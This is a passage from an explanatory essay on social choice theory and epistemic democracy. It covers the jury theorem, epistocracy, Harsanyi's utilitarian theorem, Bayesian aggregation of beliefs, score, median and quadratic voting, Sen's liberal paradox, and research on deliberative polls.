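The theorem also assumes that people vote for the answer they believe is correct. A juror may have a reason not to, even when everyone wants the correct verdict. On a jury of nine, one vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. A juror who leans towards guilt might reason that, in that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, so innocence is more likely than it seemed. The juror then votes to acquit. If all nine reason like this, they acquit a defendant they all believe is guilty.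 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reasoning undermines itself, since it assumes that the other eight vote sincerely. The problem is probably small in large electorates, because people who know their vote is unlikely to be decisive may prefer to express their opinion.

### The ranking most likely to be correct

With more than two options, a group can choose well even if each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter independently has a 40 percent chance of choosing the best of three policies and a 30 percent chance of choosing each of the others, the best policy will almost certainly get the most votes among 1,001 voters.

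If voters rank the options, majorities may form a cycle. Young uses one of Condorcet's examples to explain how Condorcet's approach deals with this. Sixty voters judge which of three policies would reduce crime most for the money: hiring police (A), longer sentences (B) or training for ex-convicts (C). Thirty-three rank A above B, 42 rank B above C, and 35 rank C above A.

Suppose that one ranking is correct, and that on each pair a voter picks the better policy with probability p, which is above one half, independently of everything else. If a given ranking is the correct one and s of the 180 pairwise judgments agree with it, the probability of this set of votes is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(180 − s). This probability rises with s, so the ranking that agrees with the most judgments is the most likely to be correct. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of them.

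| Ranking | BCA | ABC | BAC | CAB | CBA | ACB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that agree | 104 | 100 | 94 | 86 | 80 | 76 |

The best estimate is the ranking B, C, A, which reverses only the narrowest majority in the cycle. If p is 0.6, these votes are about five times as likely if the true ranking is B, C, A as if it is A, B, C. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote, the probability of B, C, A after it is about 82 percent. If p is 0.55, that probability is about 62 percent.

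This method ranks B above A although a majority prefers A to B, so it violates Arrow's independence condition, which treats votes about C as irrelevant to ranking A and B. But if the voters are estimating how well each policy works, those votes give a good reason to rank B higher, because B does far better against C than A does, and that is evidence about A and B too.

The best rule also depends on how accurate the voters are. Young found that if they are barely better than chance, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best. In the earlier election with 55 voters and five winners, that would be D. If the voters are much more accurate, it would be E, which beats every other candidate one-on-one. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) showed that only some common rules give the most likely answer under some model of independent voter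 errors, but that every rule does if the errors can depend on one another in any way. So the aim of finding the right answer helps narrow the choice of rule only if we already know a good deal about how voters err.

### Diverse groups and informed minorities

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) gave a different reason to trust large and varied groups in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. They simulated a search for the highest value on a ring of numbered points. Each searcher had a fixed set of jump lengths and stopped when no jump led to a higher value. In a team, each member started from the point where the previous one had got stuck. Teams of randomly chosen searchers tended to beat teams of the searchers who did best alone, because the best ones were similar and got stuck in the same places.

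They also proved a theorem about populations in which nobody always finds the best solution, but wherever one person gets stuck, somebody else can make progress. If such a population is big enough, a large enough random team from it will almost certainly beat an equally large team of its best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this theorem is trivial once one corrects an error in it. The theorem assumes a population so large that the "best" team consists of copies of a single person, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes. It also assumes that the random team is large enough to include everyone needed to avoid getting stuck. This is like proving that a mechanic who can repair 80 percent of faults, together with one who can repair the rest, will do better than two copies of the first. That is a reason to want variety in a team,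 but it doesn't show that variety usually matters more than ability.

Hélène Landemore's *Democratic Reason* (2013) nevertheless uses Hong and Page's result, along with the jury theorem, to argue that democracies reason well. Nobody knows which problems a country will face or whose experience will help to solve them, so she argues that it is safest to include everyone in discussion and then take a majority vote. This part of her argument survives Thompson's criticism, because it requires only that experts can share blind spots. The larger difficulty is that Hong and Page's searchers all recognise a better solution when they reach one. Mechanics can check whether an engine starts, but people who disagree about a tax cut often still disagree ten years later about whether it worked.

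The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors mostly run in the same direction. He compared the answers of about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists to a 1996 survey. The public was more hostile to markets and foreign trade, more inclined to judge prosperity by jobs rather than output, and more pessimistic. Large differences remained after he adjusted for income, ideology and other characteristics, which counts against the suggestion that economists just hold the views of well-off people. Caplan's explanation is that a voter suffers almost no consequences for holding a pleasant but false belief about tariffs, because one vote almost never decides an election.

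If Caplan is right, p, the chance that a voter is right, is below one half on some important questions, and a larger electorate makes a wrong majority more likely. His evidence supports some of his claims better than others. It treats economists' opinions as the standard, but their shared training could mislead them all in the same way. Some questions in the survey, such as whether executives' pay is too high, also mix facts with values. A public that misjudges trade might still do better than chance at choosing between two parties.

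In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be ruled incompetently, much as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. He therefore takes seriously several forms of epistocracy, or rule by the informed, such as extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge.

The mathematics partly supports Brennan. Young imagines a central bank with five members voting on interest rates, of whom two have been right 90 percent of the time and three 60 percent. With independent errors and equal votes, the majority would be right about 88 percent of the time, slightly less often than either of the better two alone. The most accurate rule still counts all five votes, but weights each by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. This gives each of the better members about 5.4 times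 the weight of a weaker one. The weaker three then decide the outcome only when the better two disagree, and the board is right about 93 percent of the time. So unequal votes can improve a decision, but the votes of people who know less may still be useful.

These weights require a record of how often each person has been right. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues against epistocracy from the lack of such a record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that some people judge politics better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Those who lose their vote could therefore reasonably refuse to be ruled by the rest. A test of political facts wouldn't meet this objection, because those who pass may be richer or better educated than average and share the same blind spots.

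Brennan can answer that citizens of a democracy are also ruled by people whose competence nobody has established. Estlund argues that unequal votes need a special justification because, unlike equal votes, they ask some citizens to accept that others are their betters. This seems right for general elections, where people dispute even what "good judgment" means. It is less persuasive against giving experts a narrow task, such as setting interest rates, when the public can check their predictions. Estlund doesn't rely on the jury theorem for his own defence of democracy, and calls it "too shaky a basis".

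### Votes as judgments about the common good

In *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986), Joshua Cohen used the idea of votes as evidence to defend the popular will against Riker. His account, quoted in Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (2015), has three parts: a standard of correct decisions that doesn't depend on the vote, votes that express beliefs about what meets this standard, and a process in which people adjust their beliefs in light of what others think. For Cohen's "reasonable populists", majority judgment is an imperfect way to find the general will.

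Ingham replied that majorities can form a cycle over such judgments too. This defeats a populist who equates the popular will with whatever a majority sincerely judges best. Cohen's populist can answer this objection, because a majority's judgment is only evidence of what is best for the country. One of the alternatives in the cycle may be best even though a majority thinks otherwise, so a cycle doesn't mean that every possible result goes against the general will.

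But a cycle can still undermine the evidence. In Ingham's example, a third of the electorate holds each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If the true ranking is transitive, the majority is wrong on at least one pair, and only a third of the voters are right about that pair. With millions of voters, this would almost never happen if they erred independently and were better than chance on every pair. Young's method can't help either, because the three rankings are equally likely under it.

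So either something misled most voters about at least one comparison, or they aren't all estimating the same thing. Since Ingham's voters are well informed, the second explanation is more natural. Perhaps one group cares most about growth, another about security and the last about equality, so each group ranks the candidates differently. All the voters sincerely judge the common good, but they disagree about what it consists of, and we can't find out who is right by counting their votes.

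Even without a cycle, Cohen's reading has a problem. If votes matter only as evidence of the general will, better evidence would be a reason to disregard them, and Brennan could say that a well-informed minority expresses the popular will more accurately than an election does. Horn, in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, argues that this approach misunderstands what voters' choices are, and that democrats should return to adding up people's preferences. A populist who wants to keep Cohen's account can borrow Estlund's objection to rule by the informed, but that objection concerns who is entitled to decide, and it would hold even if the minority were right about what the people want.

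## Would measuring the strength of preferences solve the problem?

Adding up people's preferences, as Horn recommends, requires more than a ranking from each person. Suppose 51 residents slightly prefer a pool to a library, while the other 49 badly need somewhere quiet to study. A rule that uses only rankings must treat this town the same as one where 51 residents badly want the pool and the other 49 only slightly prefer the library.

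### Comparing one person with another

Asking people to express the strength of their preferences in numbers would not solve the problem by itself. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility persists even when each person's numbers measure the gaps between options, as long as nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The zero and the size of a unit on a scale of this kind are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Suppose Ana rates the pool 8 and the library 5. We could restate her ratings as 80 and 50, or as 1 and 0, without changing anything we know about her, so a sensible rule must give the same result for all these versions. But restating can turn any two ratings into any other two in the same order, so a rule that looks only at the pool and the library can use only Ana's preference for the pool. A third option would add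 information, since we could then say, for example, that Ana places the library halfway between the pool and a car park. Independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents the rule from using that information. The rule can therefore use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

To add Ana's ratings to Ben's, someone has to decide how the two scales match, and that can determine the winner.

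| How the scales match | Ana's gain from the pool | Ben's gain from the library | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point means the same for both | 3 | 2 | Pool |
| Ben's point is worth two of Ana's | 3 | 4 | Library |
| Each person's worst option is 0 and best is 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| The same, with a car park on the list (Ana 0, Ben 3) | 0.375 | 1 | Library |

Setting everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1 makes the results depend on which other options are on the list, even though the method seems fair. Here, including the car park, which neither person wants, breaks the tie in favour of the library.

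According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any one of three kinds of comparison is enough to escape Arrow's result. If we can compare levels of welfare, we can choose the option that is best for whoever is worst off, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. If we can compare gains and losses, we can maximise utilitarian welfare, the sum of everyone's utilities. If we know only who falls below a common threshold, such as a poverty line, we can minimise the number of people below it. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's original ratings are fully comparable and that the threshold is 4. The pool has the higher sum, 11 to 10, but the other two rules select the library because the pool leaves Ben at 3. Comparable welfare therefore makes several rules possible, but people still have to choose among them.

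Whether comparisons between people mean anything depends on what welfare is. If it is a feeling, only the person who has it can observe it. If it is the satisfaction of desires, we might treat everyone's best outcomes as equally good and their worst as equally bad, but then someone who is content only with champagne has a strong claim to champagne. Income and health are much easier to compare, but adding up incomes doesn't measure what people want.

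### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the most influential argument for adding utilities in a 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He measured the strength of preferences by the risks people would take. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains his proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut, an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her.

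The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall, or moral, ranking of gambles obeys the same theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

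It follows that some weighted sum of individual utilities represents the overall ranking.

Suppose x is the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where giving them a banana each is worth 1 and a coconut each is worth 0. We can compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them a coconut each. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has a 50 percent chance of the apple in both gambles, and Bob has a 50 percent chance of the strawberry, so by the third premise the gambles are equally good. The first is worth half of x. The second is worth half the value of its heads outcome plus half the value of its tails outcome. So x must equal the sum of the values of those two outcomes.

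When Bob gets a coconut regardless, the overall ranking must match Ann's, so giving her an apple is worth 0.6 times as much as giving her a banana. If a banana for Ann alone and a banana for Bob alone are each worth 0.5, and a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob, then x = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

The theorem doesn't determine the two weights. Someone who thinks Ann's banana matters nine times as much as Bob's can accept all three premises. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if we can already compare Ann's well-being with Bob's.

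Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s, and Weymark (1991) formalised it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi's utilities describe attitudes to gambles, but utilitarianism is about well-being, and the two may not be proportional. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, the total is only about 3.2. Utilitarians consider the two situations equally good because both contain 10 units of well-being, but the sum of utilities is higher in the equal one. In that case, the theorem supports giving priority to people who are badly off.

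Harsanyi saw no point in a measure of well-being separate from the utilities, and called Sen's proposal a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" had no settled numerical meaning, much as "twice the size" could refer to a box's height or its volume. In her view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable meaning, so the dispute is mostly about words. Weymark conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that he and Sen had overlooked a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but the defence based on it did not convince him.

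Even if Greaves is right, people could settle on another meaning. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several, such as asking how many years in one state of health are worth a year in a better one. The theorem keeps much of its interest either way, because it ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk. With the square-root utility, each person should also prefer 5 units for certain to a coin toss for 10 or nothing. Someone who accepts the premises can't be cautious about risks to their own well-being while being indifferent to how well-being is distributed among people.

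The second premise is harder to defend. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that if two people need the same indivisible thing, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to one of them. But if it is equally good for either to have it, the coin toss is no better than handing it over, according to expected utility theory.

### When people disagree about facts as well as values

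Ann and Bob agree that the coin is fair, but in politics people usually disagree about the probabilities too. A government that wants to follow both their reason and their will therefore has to combine different people's beliefs about what will happen, as well as their utilities for each outcome. The best-developed standard for rational choice under uncertainty is to form one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, then choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser asked whether a group could do this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979). They wanted the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its utilities only on their utilities. They also required the group to adopt any belief that everyone shares and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that the only way to combine beliefs under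 these conditions is to copy one person's beliefs.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the conflict with an example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel to the death, and either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, so he should fight only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83 percent. Both want to fight, so each must be at least that sure he will win.

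Suppose each man is 90 percent sure he will win the duel, and each assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing. The duel then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 for each man, so both prefer to fight. A planner who averages their utilities gets (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, and so prefers no duel. To endorse the duel, a planner whose belief about the winner lies between the two men's would have to side with one man on both values and facts, by giving his utilities more than eleven twelfths of the weight and agreeing that he will very probably win.

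The general theorems cover every choice the planner might face, and under them even eleven twelfths isn't enough. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) shows that under a weak unanimity requirement and some technical assumptions, the planner must adopt one person's preferences entirely. If the planner must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, no solution exists. Exceptions arise when people's beliefs or utilities happen to be related in special ways, but a government can't rely on that.

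This is the most direct result on combining reason and will. It holds even when utilities are measured and comparable and people answer honestly. The same pattern could easily arise in ordinary politics. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a bypass because she expects it to bring more cars past her door, and her neighbour wants it because he expects it to take them away. A poll would record that they agree, even though their expectations contradict each other.

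The impossibility rests on the rule that a government must follow every unanimous preference, and the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought this rule was the mistake. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997, he called agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity" and argued that it gives an observer no reason to prefer what everyone prefers. He allowed that a unanimous vote can still make a decision legitimate, because citizens have authority over their laws. But their authority to decide doesn't make the bypass a good idea.

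Gilboa and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower rule, under which society must follow a unanimous judgment only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' possible outcomes. They proved that a society obeys this rule exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weights can be negative unless one adds further conditions. The duel falls outside the rule because the men disagree about who will win, so a planner can average both beliefs and utilities without contradiction. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine reason and will, but it requires a government that is willing to overrule a unanimous judgment in some cases.

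Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that agreement based on different tastes should count even when agreement based on different beliefs doesn't, because tastes can't be wrong. If Ana swaps an apple for Ben's orange because each prefers the other fruit, both gain. In the duel, at least one man is overconfident. The paper's version of the rule respects a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. No such belief exists for the duel, which is justified for the first man only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, and for the second only if that same chance is below one sixth.

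Even agreement about probabilities can mislead, according to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024). Suppose a leaking dam has four equally likely causes. Ana's tests leave only causes 1 and 2, and Ben's leave only causes 1 and 3. A repair would fix causes 2 and 3, so both of them give it a 50 percent chance of working and think it worth the money. Under Gilboa and colleagues' rule, society should go ahead. Averaging Ana's and Ben's beliefs still gives a 50 percent chance, but if they compared notes, they would learn that the cause is number 1 and the repair is certain to fail.

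Perhaps the model requires too much precision. Few people have an exact probability for a flood, and a government might be allowed to leave some options unranked. A planner can then respect everyone if their ranges of belief overlap, for example if Ana puts the chance between 20 and 40 percent and Ben between 30 and 50. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proved that overlap is not enough when people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. A planner who follows every unanimous preference must then give somebody zero weight unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. If Ana's most plausible figure is 30 percent and Ben's is 31, the planner has to ignore one of them. Sharing a range of beliefs doesn't guarantee sound agreement either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective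 Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who have the same range but agree on a policy for conflicting reasons.

### Ballots that record strength

Several voting methods let people report how strongly they feel. In the simplest, score voting, voters rate each option on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. A point counts the same on everyone's ballot, and the method rewards exaggeration. If Ana's true ratings are 8 for the pool and 5 for the library, she helps the pool more by reporting 10 and 0. If everyone did this, the ballots would show only which options each person supports.

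Antoinette Baujard and colleagues tested the method during the 2012 French presidential election, when about 2,340 voters in three cities also filled in experimental ballots. They reported in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (2014) that, compared with the official two-round system, the ratings favoured candidates with broad support over those who aroused strong feelings. This is a little surprising for a method meant to measure strength of preference. In *How Voters Use Grade Scales in Evaluative Voting* (2018), they compared different scales and found that the choice mattered. Negative grades in particular hurt some candidates more than others, so the wording of the scale can affect the result even if nobody exaggerates.

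Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed majority judgment to avoid adding points. Voters grade each candidate in words, from "excellent" to "reject", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. The method depends on voters meaning roughly the same thing by "good", but it doesn't assume that the step from "good" to "very good" is the same size as any other. Using the median also limits exaggeration, as it did when the town set its library budget.

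Balinski and Laraki tested majority judgment in three precincts of Orsay, near Paris, during the 2007 presidential election. About three quarters of voters there took part. François Bayrou, a centrist who had finished third in the official first round, came first. Jean-Marie Le Pen, who had finished fourth nationally, came last of the twelve candidates. About a third of participants gave their top grade to more than one candidate, which an ordinary ballot cannot record.

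However, a median can ignore almost everyone. Suppose 101 voters grade two candidates as follows.

| Voters | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Excellent | Very good |
| 1 | Acceptable | Good |
| 50 | Poor | Reject |

A's median grade is "acceptable" and B's is "good", so B wins, even though 100 of the 101 voters grade A above B. Real grades are rarely so neatly divided, but the example shows how much information the median discards.

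In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has done most to promote, voters use credits to buy votes. The price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, which gives people a reason to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. With 100 credits, someone who cares about the pool and a bus route in the ratio of 4 to 3 would buy eight votes on the first and six on the second (64 + 36 = 100).

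Giving everyone the same number of credits prevents the rich from buying more influence. But another person who cares ten times as much about both issues would buy the same eight and six votes. The way people spend their credits shows what matters most to each of them, but equal budgets treat everyone as having the same amount at stake overall. Groups can also evade the rising price. One person pays 100 credits for ten votes, while ten people who coordinate can cast one vote each for a total of 10 credits.

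In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild*, David Quarfoot and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned survey respondents to quadratic voting or an ordinary agreement scale. They found initial evidence that quadratic voting measured the views of the most motivated people more clearly. In *I Can Show What I Really Like*, Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that when people had enough credits, their quadratic voting answers matched their later choices, which had real consequences, better than ratings did. Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested quadratic voting on Californians with four proposals prepared for the 2016 ballot. Some minorities with intense preferences won, and total welfare, calculated from the intensities people reported, was higher than under majority rule.

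In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used 100 credits each to rank more than a hundred bills that were competing for money, and a bill on equal pay came first. So a group can use the method to help set priorities. But none of these trials could show whether one person's credit represented as much welfare as another's, because there was no independent measure of welfare to compare the credits with.

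### Unanimity against rights

Dowding wanted to use a right, rather than a cleverer way to count votes, to protect the theologians who couldn't drink beer. Sen showed that even a very small right can conflict with unanimity. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he imagined a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom he later called Prude and Lewd. Prude could read it, Lewd could read it, or nobody could read it.

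| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy the book but would rather have Prude read it.

Suppose each person may decide whether to read the book if the other isn't going to. Prude doesn't want to read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd does want to, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so unanimity puts "Prude" above "Lewd", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can accept every possible profile, respect unanimity, give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, and always avoid such cycles. The proof doesn't use independence, so the result holds even if that condition is dropped.

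Better information about welfare doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that Prude's utility is 10 if nobody reads the book, 4 if Prude reads it and 0 if Lewd does, while Lewd's is 10 if Prude reads it, 5 if Lewd does and 0 if nobody does. The total is highest, at 14, if Prude reads the book, so maximizing it requires Prude to read it. If Prude's distaste is stronger and "nobody" is worth 30 to Prude, maximizing the total means forbidding Lewd to read it. A sum of utilities always respects unanimity and never produces a cycle, so with these rankings it must override one of the two rights, whatever the numbers are.

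Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to, and both would be better off. Sen replied that someone would then have to check that Prude was really reading and that Lewd wasn't, which is an odd thing for a liberal society to enforce. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought rights shouldn't enter the collective ranking. People exercise their rights, and society chooses among the remaining possibilities. On this view Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the opposite. Nozick's approach avoids the cycle by accepting that rights can override a unanimous preference.

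This may be less of a loss than it sounds. Prude wants to keep the book away from Lewd, while Lewd wants to see Prude shocked, so their agreement looks spurious in Mongin's sense even though neither is mistaken about any fact. If preferences about other people's reading don't count, the unanimity disappears and both rights can stand. But somebody has to decide which of people's preferences concern only their own affairs, and neither rankings nor utilities contain that information.

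## Can discussion produce a will that can be aggregated?

The procedures described so far try to combine people's existing preferences. Prude and Lewd, for example, submit their rankings without talking about the book. Deliberative democrats think people form their preferences through politics, so a democracy should let them hear balanced information and the other side's arguments before it counts those preferences. *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (Miller, 1992) contrasts this idea with the "liberal" view of democracy as adding up individual preferences. Schumpeter also thought that politics creates preferences, but he was thinking of advertising, whereas deliberative democrats want preferences that people would keep after hearing the objections to them.

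In 1986 the political theorist Jon Elster described the most ambitious version of the idea, in which rational discussion would produce unanimous preferences and remove "any need for an aggregation mechanism". Few people now expect unanimity, and a more modest claim has replaced it.

### Agreeing on the question

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003) that discussion can create the conditions under which voting gives coherent results. List distinguished agreement on the answer from "meta-level" agreement on what the issue is about.

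Suppose a town is choosing between coal, gas and wind power. Between them, residents start with every possible ranking. As they talk, they come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. Each resident decides how much cleanliness is worth and ranks the options accordingly. Some rank coal first, then gas, then wind. Others rank them in reverse, and those in between put gas first. They still disagree, but nobody ranks gas last. Their preferences are now single-peaked along the line from coal to gas to wind, so majority preferences can't form a cycle.

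*Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) summarises an objection by the philosophers Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello that this requires a good deal of agreement. Residents must settle on the same single dimension, understand it in the same way and place every option on it in the same order. Discussion could also divide them. If someone points out that the gas comes from a hostile country, some residents may sensibly rank it last, and the issue then has two dimensions.

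### What happened in deliberative polls

Researchers can test whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peakedness. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups, where moderators try to stop anyone from dominating, and put questions to panels of opposing experts and policymakers. They then answer the original interview questions again.

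The polls asked participants to rank options on thirteen issues. For each issue, List and colleagues arranged the options on whichever line fitted the most participants, then calculated the share whose rankings were single-peaked on it.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Fit before | Fit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Texas energy policies, sharing property tax around New Haven | 7 | 49% | 63% |
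| Moderate: the goals of Texas energy policy | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High: Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 3 | 75% | 74% |

The largest change was on sharing property tax among the towns around New Haven, where the fit rose from 52 to 80 percent. The four tax options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. An experiment within that poll suggests that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the tax first and half discussed the airport first, and each half's rankings of the tax options became more orderly mainly during its session on the tax.

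List and colleagues suggest that the high-attention issues barely moved because people had already discussed them. The figures give only weak support for this. Each of those issues had three options, and with three options and no ties, at least two thirds of people always fit some line. This is because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people, and putting that option in the middle makes everyone else's rankings single-peaked. A fit of 75 percent is therefore only about a quarter of the way from the minimum to a perfect score. The low-attention issues, which had four options and a minimum of 33 percent, started almost as far along, at 23 percent of the way, and rose to 44 percent of the way. So the familiar issues had plenty of room to improve. Riker had predicted something like this, accepting that discussion could give voters a shared view of the political dimension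 but expecting it only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without getting much attention, which is true of energy policy.

On nine of the thirteen issues, two randomly chosen participants became less likely to have the same favourite, so participants weren't simply coming to agree on the answer. They also don't seem to have just copied the rankings of politicians they liked. Where the polls tested factual knowledge, the fit rose by 15 percentage points among those who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the rest. On the high-attention issues, it rose by 8 points in the first group and fell by 11 in the second. This is suggestive, but people who know more about an issue may also know more about where their party stands on it.

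All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner before the discussions, so none needed discussion to produce one. Discussion did change which option won on eight of them. In one Texas poll of 232 people, the number whose first choice was energy conservation rose from 25 to 115, and conservation replaced wind and solar power as the Condorcet winner. Discussion may make cycles less likely, but in these polls it had a larger effect on what participants wanted.

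### How discussion can create a cycle

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated discussions to test whether discussion always makes preferences more orderly. People in the model start with random rankings of three options and take turns announcing them. After each announcement, every listener adopts the ranking that best balances closeness to their own view and the speaker's. Discussion usually helped, whether or not people reached agreement at the meta-level. But when people gave a lot of extra weight to their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences.

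The reason is easiest to see in the version Sahrani ran without ties. For each possible new ranking, a listener counts the pairs of options it orders differently from their old ranking, and the pairs it orders differently from the speaker's. The listener squares both counts, takes a weighted average, and adopts the ranking with the lowest result. Suppose everyone gives 80 percent of the weight to their own ranking and Ana speaks first.

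| | Before | After Ana speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Ben | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| Carla | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Majority | B, C, A | A over B, B over C, C over A |

Ben disagrees with Ana on all three pairs. Keeping his ranking scores 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while adopting her order on one pair scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so he takes the lower score and swaps A and B. He could equally have swapped B and C, and the model picks at random. Carla disagrees with Ana on two pairs. Keeping her ranking scores 0.8 and changing one pair scores 1, so she doesn't move. Ben's swap turns a consistent majority ranking into a cycle. Nobody moves again, because nobody now hears a ranking exactly opposite to their own. If everyone gave their own view only 60 percent of the weight, Carla would have moved too.

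In Sahrani's simulations with 51 people, no cycles remained when people gave their own views less than about 73 percent of the weight. Between 73 and 85 percent, groups that started with consistent majorities sometimes ended up with cycles, but only under one of the three measures of distance between rankings that he tried. The simulations show that discussion among stubborn people can create a cycle, but they don't show that this happens often, because real people respond to reasons and don't start with random opinions.

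### Organisers, speakers and stand-ins

Whoever organises a discussion can shape its result without saying anything misleading. Texas electricity companies commissioned six of the nine polls that List and colleagues studied. The British poll asked for a ranking of three possible changes to the monarchy, without the option of keeping it as it was. For a later poll about reforming American democracy, Fishkin and his colleagues had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals, according to Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please*. A balanced panel offers reasonable protection against partisan bias, but not against leaving out ideas that neither side would think of.

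Some participants also have more influence than others, and good manners may not prevent this. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used a similar model to measure the advantage of speaking first. In large simulated groups, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the final group ranking, or tied for closest, in more than 35 percent of runs, compared with about 8 percent for an ordinary participant. In all but very small groups, speaking first mattered more than having the most respected opinion. This happens even though nobody in the model reasons badly, because early speakers sway the others before anyone else has a turn. Drawing lots for the speaking order would be fair, but the outcome would still depend on the draw. The first speaker also tended to have more influence in the simulated groups whose preferences became more orderly,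 so an orderly result isn't necessarily a sign of good discussion.

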